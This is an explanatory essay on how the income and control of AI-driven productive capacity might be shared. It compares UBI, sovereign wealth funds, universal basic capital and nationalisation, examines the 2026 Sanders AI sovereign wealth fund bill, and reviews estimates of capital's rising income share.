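# Sharing the gains from transformative AI: how distributive principles rank the options, and whether control of capital must count

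## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence, including robotics, that can do nearly all economically valuable work. It does not exist yet. If it arrives, few people will be able to live on wages, and most income will go to whoever owns the machines unless societies arrange something else. Economists and philosophers have proposed several arrangements, including regular cash payments to everyone, public investment funds, shares for each citizen and outright public ownership. Choosing between them requires a view about what makes one way of sharing income better or fairer than another. It also requires a view about whether control of the machines needs to be shared too, since two schemes can pay people the same amounts but put different people in charge of the machines.

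### Two societies with the same incomes

The problem is older than modern AI. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, the British economist Meade (1964) asked what would happen if automation let a small group of property owners collect nearly everything an economy produces. He pictured a few enormously rich families and a mass of poor people working as their butlers and kitchen maids, and called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise. One remedy was to tax the owners and pay everyone else. Another was to spread ownership so that every citizen drew an income from property.

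These two remedies can produce the same incomes. In an invented example, two societies each have 100 people and machines that produce 10,000 units of income a year without human labour. In the taxed society, five people own all the machines. Each of them receives 2,000 units and pays 1,900 in tax, and the government divides the 9,500 units it collects equally among the other 95 people. In the shared society, each person owns one hundredth of the machines. Everyone in both societies ends the year with 100 units. Is one society more just, or better in some other way?

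Meade thought that spread ownership was better, partly because very high taxes discourage work, saving and risk-taking. The invented example sets that reason aside by giving both societies the same output. His other reason still applies: people with property can live on it for a time, so they can refuse an employer or stand up to an official, while people without it must keep qualifying for income from employers or officials. "An unequal distribution of property means an unequal distribution of power," Meade wrote, even where taxes have evened out incomes. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and he combines at least two complaints. One is that people without property are insecure, which concerns their future income. Another is that they have less power and status, which might be bad however secure they are.

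### Capital, labour and their shares

Productive capacity means the things that generate output. In an economy that runs on AI, these are mainly computing hardware, robots, models, energy supply and the firms that hold them. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labour share by dividing what employers pay for labour by the value of output (*Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.8%, the lowest yet (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). A different measure from the Commerce Department puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income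 in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

The other half is not the same as the capital share, because gross income includes taxes and depreciation (the wearing-out of equipment), which nobody receives as profit, and because a shopkeeper's earnings mix pay for work with a return on property. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, finds that labour's share is within its historical range once taxes and depreciation are excluded. Most of the long fall in the headline figure also came before 2010. The record low is therefore weak evidence that AI has already moved income from workers to owners.

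The case that transformative AI would do so rests on theory. In a competitive market the wage follows what one more worker would add to output, and Meade pointed out that automation can lower this addition even while it raises output per head. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model the extreme case, assuming an AI that can replace people in every essential task. Human work then stops being necessary, the scarce input is the physical capital on which the AI runs, such as computers and robots, and the share of income going to that capital rises towards 100%. This result depends heavily on the assumption of full replacement. In the same model, workers keep a lasting share if AI remains a tool that needs human operators.

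How much a falling labour share affects particular people depends on who owns the property. Meade calculated the richest group's share of total income as *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*, where *q* is the labour share, *p* is the group's fraction of all property income, and *l* is its fraction of all earnings. For the richest 5% in Britain in 1959, he estimated *p* at 66% and *l* at 17%. With a labour share of 85%, they received 24% of all income, and a fall to 75% would have raised this to 29%. With a labour share of zero, they would have received 66%, because all income would have come from property. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* likewise argues that the effect of new machines on workers depends on who owns them.

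### Splitting ownership: income, control and sale

"Who owns the machines?" can have several correct answers at once. The legal scholar A. M. Honoré divided ordinary ownership into eleven parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* lists. They include the rights to use a thing, manage it, take its income, consume or destroy it, and transfer it. Different people can hold these rights, so one person may take the income from a machine while another manages it. Three of the rights matter most for sharing the gains from AI. An income right is a claim to part of what an asset earns, with no say over its use. A control right is the power to decide how the asset is used, including the power to withhold it. The third is the right to sell the asset.

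Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, has different holders for each. Under the deal that Meta (2025) announced, a joint venture owns the campus. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. The two committed about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network infrastructure, and Blue Owl raised part of its money from bond investors. Meta manages the property and rents the whole campus from the venture on extendable leases that initially last four years.

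Outside investors therefore hold most of the right to income. Meta pays rent to the venture, which passes it on to its owners, and the Blue Owl side has bondholders to repay. As the tenant, Meta controls what the campus computes. The venture holds the title, which normally carries the power to sell the campus. If Meta leaves, the venture keeps the buildings, though Meta has promised a capped payment under certain conditions during the first 16 years. Stan (2026), in *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*, reported that Hyperion's cost had passed $50 billion. In the same month, Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture*, described a similar structure for a second campus, in El Paso, where outside funds again own 80% and Meta leases the site back.

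Accountants have had trouble deciding who controls Hyperion. *Beyond the hype*, by deepquarry and McKenna, explains that American rules make a company put a venture of this kind on its own books if the company has both power over the activities that most affect the venture's results and a significant stake in the gains or losses. Meta kept the venture off its books, stating in its annual report, as quoted by the finance publication IFR, that it lacks the power to direct those activities. Meta's auditor accepted this but called the judgment especially challenging, a remark that deepquarry and McKenna warn against treating as an accusation. A firm can thus decide what every computer on a site does without controlling the venture that owns the site, because deciding what the machines do is different from directing the activities that make the investment pay. A claim that somebody "controls"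 productive capacity is therefore unclear unless it specifies which decisions they control.

For people who depend on machines they do not own, the owner's decision to stop running them may matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of a steel factory whose owner is free to close it for her own reasons, regardless of the effect on the town. If the workers occupy the plant to keep it running, she can have the police remove them.

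In *Distributive Justice and the Complex Structure of Ownership* (1994), the philosopher John Christman proposed dividing ownership into control rights and income rights, because control rights protect a person's autonomy while income rights serve individual and social interests in how wealth is distributed. Reviewing the article, Weithman (1995) found the line between the two unclear, since running a business on one's own land is both a use of the land and a way to earn from it. Weithman added that control rights serve other people's interests too, which is why a state may forbid landowners to dump hazardous chemicals carelessly. If that is right, a rule about how owners may run their data centres can help define what their property right includes, and need not be an attack on property any more than a tax is.

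The right to sell is hard to classify in this scheme because Christman's two definitions put versions of it on both sides. It gives small owners the independence that Meade valued by letting them sell and live on the proceeds. It also lets ownership become concentrated again through voluntary sales.

Meade's plan for spread ownership would give citizens an income and something to sell, but hardly any say over the machines. Insurance companies and investment trusts would pool people's small holdings, and specialists would choose the investments. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, sees the same gap between ownership and control in large public companies, where many people hold shares but executives make the decisions, and in undemocratic states, where a small elite can run "collective" property for itself. The invented example therefore needs the further assumption that, in the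 shared society, each person's share carries one vote on how the machines are used, and that its owner may sell it.

### What a distributive principle has to settle

An arrangement is a full set of rules for who receives the income from productive capacity and who controls that capacity. A distributive principle ranks arrangements by what people get under them. Some principles add up everyone's well-being, while others, such as the philosopher John Rawls's, give priority to the people who have least. Applying either kind requires first deciding what to count. Income is the easiest to measure. Well-being is closer to what people want income for, and someone with a costly illness gets less of it from the same income. A principle might instead count resources, which include property and skills as well as income, or it might count power over decisions that affect oneself and others. The taxed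 and shared societies are equal on income but differ on property and power.

Growiec and colleagues use two measures of inequality that show this. The first is the variance of disposable incomes, which is the average squared gap between each person's income and the mean. In the invented example, it is zero in both societies. The second measures how unevenly people hold capital, skills and AI, and it would differ between the two societies. But it reflects only how much each person holds, not who gives the orders, so a share without a vote would count as much as a share with one.

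Ranking the options also requires deciding whose holdings count. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality within one country's population, so they leave out profits that go to foreign owners. They note that domestic inequality is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to a self-directing AI. The difference would matter a great deal under a principle that counted foreigners. They propose no such principle, but describe how policies would change inequality and leave open how much inequality is acceptable.

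### Three ways for control to count

Here, *y* is the list of everyone's incomes and *c* describes who controls what. Control can enter a ranking in three ways.

Control of capital may not count at all. The ranking then depends on *y* alone, and the taxed and shared societies tie. One reason to take this view is that people pay for food and heating with income, and a one-hundredth vote on how a data centre is run doesn't pay for either. Some arguments for sharing the gains from AI also don't require sharing control. Furendal considers the claim that AI companies owe the public compensation for training their models on a common stock of human writing and art, and concludes that cash payments or capital grants might settle the debt without changing who owns the companies.

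Control may count because it affects later incomes. The ranking is still based only on incomes, but it now includes future ones, which depend on *c*. Suppose, to add another invented number, that the five owners in the taxed society have a one-in-ten chance of getting the tax repealed within ten years. Each of the other 95 people can then expect 90 units in the tenth year instead of 100, and each owner can expect 290. The two societies no longer tie, provided that equal incomes are safer in the shared society. They might not be, because its citizens could sell their shares cheaply or a government could seize them. If that risk were just as large and led to the same incomes, the two societies would tie again.

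Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, set out both sides of the dispute over that risk in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. On one side, industrial economies needed skilled workers and brought them together in cities, where they could strike, and this may be part of why elites conceded votes and welfare. People whose labour is worth little gain no leverage by threatening to strike. On the other side, nearly every rich country already pays large sums to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. These people also keep their votes, which gives them some influence over the owners of capital. This record is encouraging, but it comes from countries where most adults still work, pay taxes and expect to be old one day, so it is weaker evidence about a country where almost nobody's work is needed.

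Or control may count in itself, as one of the things an arrangement distributes. The ranking then depends on both *y* and *c*, and the shared society can rank higher even if the payments in the taxed society are perfectly safe. Furendal gives a democratic argument of this kind, that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them and that decisions about AI apply to nearly everyone. An obvious reply is that one vote in a hundred gives a person little say. Perhaps the shared society's advantage is less that each person gains control than that no five people control the rest.

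Many arguments about ownership mix the second and third ways. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling where private owners could grow strong enough to threaten the institutions that promote justice and democracy, a worry about both future payments and political equality. A thought experiment can separate the two ways by supposing that nobody could ever stop or shrink the payments in the taxed society. Anyone who then finds the two societies equally good cared about control as a cause, while anyone who still prefers the shared one thinks control counts in itself.

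To compare real proposals, we also need to describe each by its income and control rights, estimate who would receive what, and rank the results under several principles. We can then test whether the ranking changes when control counts in either way, and check the answer against experience with public funds and share schemes.

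## Describing each arrangement by who gets the income and who holds control

Proposals with the same name can have very different terms. Four questions distinguish them: who receives the income from productive capacity, who decides what the machines do, whether recipients can sell their claim to the income, and who can cancel that claim.

The arrangement closest to the present one leaves productive capacity with private owners and relies on their gifts. A windfall clause would make giving an obligation. In a 2020 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a sizeable fraction of world output. Signing costs a company little at first, because it will probably never earn that much, and its shareholders keep all their votes.

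Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Universal basic services would give everyone free public services covering all basic needs, including food and housing. A sovereign wealth fund holds assets that the state owns for the public, and the state spends or pays out the returns. Universal basic capital (UBC) is a grant of income-earning assets, such as shares, that each person holds in their own name. Under nationalisation, the state takes over whole companies.

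| Arrangement | Who gets the income | Who decides what the machines do | Can a recipient sell the claim? | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership with philanthropy | Owners, and whoever they choose to help | Owners | No, because recipients have no claim | Each donor, at any time |
| Windfall clause | Owners; above a set profit level, also the beneficiaries | Owners | No | Nobody alone once a company has signed, though courts could void the contract |
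| UBI | Owners after tax; everyone receives cash | Owners, within the law | Only by borrowing against future payments, if the law allows it | The legislature |
| Universal basic services | Owners after tax; everyone receives services | Owners, within the law | No | The legislature |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, which pays it out or spends it | The fund's managers, as far as its votes reach | Citizens cannot; the fund can sell its assets | The legislature |
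| UBC | Each shareholder | Each shareholder, if the shares carry votes | Yes, unless the law restricts sales | The holder, by selling; the state, by taxing or seizing shares |
| Nationalisation | The state | Ministers or the managers they appoint | No | The government, by selling the companies |

Some of these answers depend on details that a government could change. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might forbid people to borrow against their UBI, as American law does with Social Security. Without such a ban, a person could trade ten years of payments for a lump sum today. Under UBC, a government might similarly limit sales to stop people from losing their capital, but that would remove some of the independence that owning it gives them. A sovereign wealth fund can resemble either of two other rows, because Alaska's pays citizens cash while Norway's helps finance public services.

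Some arrangements are also harder to cancel than others. A legislature can end a UBI by stopping the payments, but to end UBC it would have to take property from millions of people or tax away what the property earns. Whether this makes the income from UBC any safer depends on politics as well as law.

### Trammell and Ho's ordering

Trammell and Ho rank five schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. They set aside how the state raises the money and how much it raises, so that the schemes differ only in how they distribute it. Philanthropy gives the least control, followed by UBI, a sovereign wealth fund and UBC. A version of UBC in which people can physically switch their machines off gives the most.

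Under philanthropy, citizens depend on the owners' goodwill. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who need one another's cooperation and cooperate only with those who make an annual gift to everyone else. This could last a long time, but a quarrel among the owners could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. With a UBI, citizens keep their ordinary vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state votes as a shareholder. The state keeps those votes and its dividends even if a company moves abroad, where domestic taxes and regulations may not reach it. UBC gives the shareholder votes directly to citizens, so no official has to cast them.

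The last step is a thought experiment in which the state gives each citizen some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then halt production as strikers do, even after their labour had lost its value. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would endanger critical infrastructure. They use it to show what very direct control would involve.

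Being able to switch off one's own share of the machines gives a different power from a vote. If 40 of the 100 people in the invented shared society wanted to halt production and 60 didn't, the 40 would lose a vote. But if each person could switch off a hundredth of the machines, the same 40 could halt 4,000 of the 10,000 units of output. This power helps a minority that the majority mistreats, but it also lets a minority threaten to halt production unless everyone else meets its demands. The calculation assumes that the machines can run separately. If they all needed one shared power supply, whoever could switch it off could shut down the whole economy.

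Universal basic services are missing from the ordering. They would probably rank no higher than UBI, because people can buy voting shares with cash but not with free meals. Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out control at all, when people could use their UBI to buy as much of it as they wanted. They give three possible reasons. People might save too little or invest badly because they are used to living on wages. Concentrated control might harm everyone, so that each person who buys a share also protects others who didn't pay for it. And a large fund might manage investments, or use its votes, more cheaply than millions of small holders could. The second reason matters most for deciding between cash and capital, because it would apply even if everyone managed their own money perfectly.

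The ordering is weakest between the sovereign wealth fund and UBC. Trammell and Ho concede that control has several dimensions, and that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than scattered shares would. In a variation on the invented example, one company owns all the machines, its five founders keep 50 of its 100 votes, and the other 95 people receive the remaining 50. If those 95 people hold their votes individually and a fifth of them don't vote, the founders win 50 to 40 even if the rest all vote against them. If a public fund holds those 50 votes instead, it can cast them all, and the founders can't pass anything without its agreement.

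A drawback of the fund is that a bare majority can control all 50 of its votes. If 48 of the 95 people choose its manager, the manager can cast every vote as those 48 wish, and the other 47 have no share of their own to vote differently or sell. UBC gives each person more independence, while the fund gives citizens as a group more influence over the company, so which one gives "more control" depends on which of these a person cares about.

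Trammell and Ho also write that any fund or UBC scheme unambiguously gives citizens more control than a UBI does. This is true only if the shares have votes and somebody uses them for the citizens. They note that shares may be non-voting, and such shares give people something to sell but no new say over the machines. Nationalisation, also missing from their ordering, is similarly hard to rank. It lets the state control every decision, and so gives citizens as a group more potential control than any fund with a partial stake, but it gives an individual citizen no control beyond a vote in elections.

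### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The most detailed current proposal is a bill that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a new federal commission would "exercise all voting and governance rights" that come with the fund's shares, and citizens would receive neither shares nor votes. In the senator's own article, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the federal government also holds the voting shares. Before the bill's text came out, however, Fortune (2026) reported that the fund would give ordinary Americans voting rights and seats on boards.

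The bill would tax companies whose yearly receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics exceed $200 million. They would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, since 50 new shares would give the government only a third. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

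The bill would also tax later share issues, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. A company that paid its staff with ten new shares would owe the government ten more, so the public stake would stay at half. The company would also have to match each class of share, including any founders' shares with extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would end up with 30% and the fund would have 50%.

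Companies that do both AI and other business would have 90 days to separate the two. After that, an AI company could not enter a joint venture with any company outside the sector. Read literally, this ban would threaten deals like Meta's Hyperion venture.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The President would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists of candidates. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would supply those for the other three. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the lists as bipartisan. The bill caps each party at four commissioners and requires the two leaders to consult senior members of both parties about five of the seats, but the leaders would still write the lists. Commissioners would serve for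 five years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would elect as many company directors as its shares allowed, and those directors could pursue the same goals without liability, even against the company's financial interests. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any motion that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. It would have to publish its voting record every quarter. Citizens would therefore influence the company through the politicians they elect, the commissioners those politicians choose and the directors those commissioners elect.

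The bill would give citizens a weaker right to income than the press release suggests. It only authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. Congress would have to pass a further law to release the money, and could spend it on health care, education, housing or the environment instead of cash payments. According to the press release, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000, and the bill would "guarantee" that the gains improve everyone's lives. But a citizen could not demand the $1,000, sell the right to it or stop Congress from spending it on something else.

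Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill says only that no payout may *require* a sale. That does not clearly prevent the commission from choosing to sell.

The bill, S. 4825, has one sponsor. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists its last action as referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day its sponsor introduced it. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers approve it first.

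### Objections to the bill

*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) argues that the fund can't keep its votes and pay out cash at the same time. Technology companies reinvest most of their profits, so their owners gain mainly from rising share prices and must sell shares to turn those gains into cash. Cameron calculates that a 5% payout is about ten times what technology shares usually pay in cash. At the usual rate, $7 trillion of shares would bring in roughly $100 a year for each American, compared with $1,000 at 5%. If the fund instead sold a twentieth of its remaining shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

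Sanders told reporters that dividends would finance the payouts, but he acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet. The objection is strong against the promise of an early $1,000. It is weaker in an economy where AI does nearly all the work, because companies that collected most of the national income could pay large dividends without anyone selling shares. A fund with half of the votes could also press them to pay. Cameron replies that forced dividends would slow the growth the fund is meant to share, and that the shares would lose value as soon as the government took half of each company with the stated aim of slowing it down.

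American Action Forum, a conservative research group, objects to the control terms because it expects the commission to pursue political aims instead of the interests of companies and their customers. This will not persuade supporters of the bill, who want public aims to override profit in some cases. Sanders said that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. The group's point about competition is harder to answer. Companies could use their connection to the government to win contracts or to get rules that keep out newcomers. The commission's directors would also sit on the boards of rival companies, which American competition law generally forbids. The bill bans the commission from coordinating rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the directors all have the same goals.

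Ownership may also compromise the government as a regulator. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, points out that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. A stake that large would give the government a reason to help the company grow. A UBI funded by taxing AI profits would also make the government depend to some extent on the industry's success. But a general tax brings in money whichever company succeeds, while a shareholding rewards the government for favouring the companies it has shares in.

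DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds grew from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. The bill's rationale is that AI is also a public resource, because companies built it from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. Furendal's point about compensation for training data applies here too. Cash might be enough to compensate people for this material, so the argument doesn't establish a claim to votes, let alone to half of each company.

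A government can also gain control of AI companies without buying or taking shares. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign plan from Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, would make a majority of board seats at leading AI companies publicly appointed or democratically elected. Shareholders would keep their shares, and this rule would give the public no part of the profits. A UBI does nearly the reverse, giving people income without changing who controls the companies. Alternatively, public institutions could build AI themselves. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) prefers this approach and cites Apertus, a Swiss public model that performs less well than the leading commercial systems but is far more transparent.

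### What companies and governments are offering

OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The Sanders bill quotes this phrase as evidence of industry support, but the phrase doesn't specify who would vote, since a stake could be a voting share or only a right to part of the returns. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

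A more concrete version appeared in July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, and hoped other AI companies would do the same. The shares might have gone into Trump accounts (government-backed investment accounts for children) or some other vehicle. Shares in personal accounts would be a small form of UBC, while shares in a government fund would belong to the state. Cameron cites a later newspaper report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, privately denied the plan.

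President Trump has described the idea as a form of ownership but has not settled the terms. "It almost becomes a partnership with the American public," he told reporters in June (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Partners in a business normally have some say in running it, but the stakes under discussion ranged from 1% to 5%, too small to decide most votes. His administration's existing deals show that shares need not bring control. When the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with its board on most matters. By contrast, the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions without owning much of the company.

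Vice President JD Vance has come closer to asking for control, though for workers rather than the state. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* quotes him as saying that a worker whose life AI has transformed should "have a seat at the table". It is unclear whether he meant board seats, votes or only consultation.

In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but DeHaven notes that an executive order can't create one. Cameron quotes an October 2026 interview in which Trump was asked about a public stake in AI companies and replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Later that month Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were considering how to use such stakes for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind.

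Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats income and control as separate problems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, people could receive either a UBI funded by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains, or universal capital accounts. He would control AI through regulation, and doesn't propose giving the public votes in AI companies. Outside experts would test powerful models, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, so each needs checks on its power. His proposal would give the state a veto over some of the most dangerous decisions, but no say over ordinary ones such as prices, layoffs or who gets to use the machines.

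A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties each policy to a level of unemployment. At around 5%, the company would let existing capital accounts, which can hold only index funds, also hold stakes in AI companies. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* adds that people could withdraw money while changing careers, so these holdings would be easier to turn into cash than a share of a national fund. Anthropic mentions basic income and sovereign wealth funds only for unprecedented unemployment, where it says it is less certain of the right answers. Its earlier list of policy ideas included a sovereign wealth fund, but Anthropic presented those ideas as not necessarily its own positions. The Sanders bill therefore overstates Anthropic's support when it lists the company among those that have proposed such a fund.

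The British MP Liam Byrne bases the public's claim to the gains on what it contributes. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), writing in his own name in August, suggests expanding the state's existing UK Sovereign AI Fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would take "a share of the upside" when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. Grid connections are one such asset, since some companies face a wait until 2033. A share of the upside is a right to income. The state might gain more control from the bargain itself, because a government that decides who gets a grid connection can attach conditions to it whether or not it owns shares.

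### When "public ownership" is only an income right

The term "public ownership" is often applied to all these plans, but it misleads when the public would receive only money. It fits nationalisation and half of the Sanders bill's design, since a public body would hold real voting power. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* argues that UBI, basic capital funds and sovereign wealth funds would all give households modest payouts with no part in governance. That criticism is too broad, since personal shares can carry votes and a fund can use its votes for the public, but it is right about any plan that leaves the votes with their current holders.

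A last variation on the invented example shows that a true statement about ownership can mislead about control. Suppose the five founders keep all the voting shares in the machines, and these shares earn 5% of the income. A public fund holds non-voting shares that earn the other 95%, and pays it all out to the other 95 people. Each of the 100 people gets 100 units a year. A politician could truthfully announce that the public owns 95% of the machines. Yet the five founders still make every decision about them, as they did in the taxed society, where the public owned nothing.

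## Estimating who would receive what

A right to part of the income from machines is worth more when that income makes up a larger share of national income. How large that share could become depends mostly on whether machines will still need workers.

### Why capital's share may rise

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. For example, if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2 (Albrecht 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). Capital and labour are complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

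The difference matters when people accumulate capital. If capital per worker grows by a factor of *g*, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of *g* raised to the power 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and capital per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on each unit of capital falls so much that capital's share drops to 20%. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls less and the share rises to about 41%.

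Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that advanced AI and robotics would push the elasticity above 1. In the past, extra capital was of little use without extra workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated capital, they therefore lowered their own returns and raised wages, which helps explain why capital's share in rich countries long stayed between 20% and 40%. But if robots can build and run other robots, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, and capital's share could rise to 100%. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to keep concentrating unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future.

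A review of 2,419 estimates found that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past, at least in the United States. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the question as less settled and cautions that much of the measured rise in capital's share may come from housing and firms' higher profit margins. A single elasticity for the whole economy may also be the wrong measure. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share approaches 100% even when the economy's tasks complement one another, because machines keep taking over tasks from people.

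Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates that an expansion of AI reduces labour's share once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but reduces wages only when it exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of total income, but the total grows enough to raise their pay. The figure of 3 depends on the model's other settings, but as long as the two thresholds differ, the labour share is a poor guide to whether workers are getting poorer.

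*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that labour's share of income then falls from 60% to 45%, while output is 32% larger. If output starts at 100 units, labour income goes from 60 to about 59 and capital income from 40 to about 73, so owners of capital would receive all the growth.

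### How concentrated incomes could become

A high capital share makes incomes very unequal only if few people own the capital. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held their wealth in the same fund, which owned a slice of all capital, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75.

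They expect it to go higher because poorer and richer Americans hold different kinds of wealth. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Company shares should gain more from automation, and their ownership is far more concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorest half own 1%. These figures would give a Gini of 0.90 if everyone within each group owned the same amount, but they don't, so the true figure is higher. Ownership of private start-ups is more concentrated still.

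From this, Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality would settle at a Gini of "say, 0.95" if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 is a plausible guess based on current shareholdings rather than a model. Trammell and Patel think that inequality would keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in fast-growing private firms that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A family that spent its fortune would also have no wages with which to rebuild it.

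Today's shareholdings might be a poor guide to who would receive AI's earnings if people compete for ownership before transformative AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI takes over all labour at once and that households then receive the AI's earnings in proportion to their wealth raised to a power, *λ*. A household with ten times another's wealth receives ten times as much if *λ* is 1, a hundred times as much if *λ* is 2, and the same amount if *λ* is 0. People who expect *λ* to be above 0 save more beforehand, but they can't all increase their shares, so they give up consumption without gaining from it. In the baseline case, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Maresca doesn't derive *λ* from evidence, and says that politics as well as markets could determine it.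 A government that gave everyone an equal claim to the AI's earnings would set *λ* to 0.

Surveyed economists expect much less concentration. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The economists expect the richest tenth of households to hold 75% of American wealth by 2050, up from 71.2% now, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. This forecast barely conflicts with Trammell and Patel's, because theirs assumes transformative AI and this one doesn't. The current share is also uncertain. Barr (2026), a governor of the U.S. Federal Reserve, puts it at 59% in his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. The gap between the two measurements is about three times the rise the economists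 forecast.

### Would capital's share reach 100%?

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share, but argues that it can stop well short of 100%. Workers would earn nothing only if machines could replace them perfectly in everything. Otherwise, labour's share can approach zero only if capital keeps growing faster than labour without limit, but people will keep adding machines only while the return is high enough.

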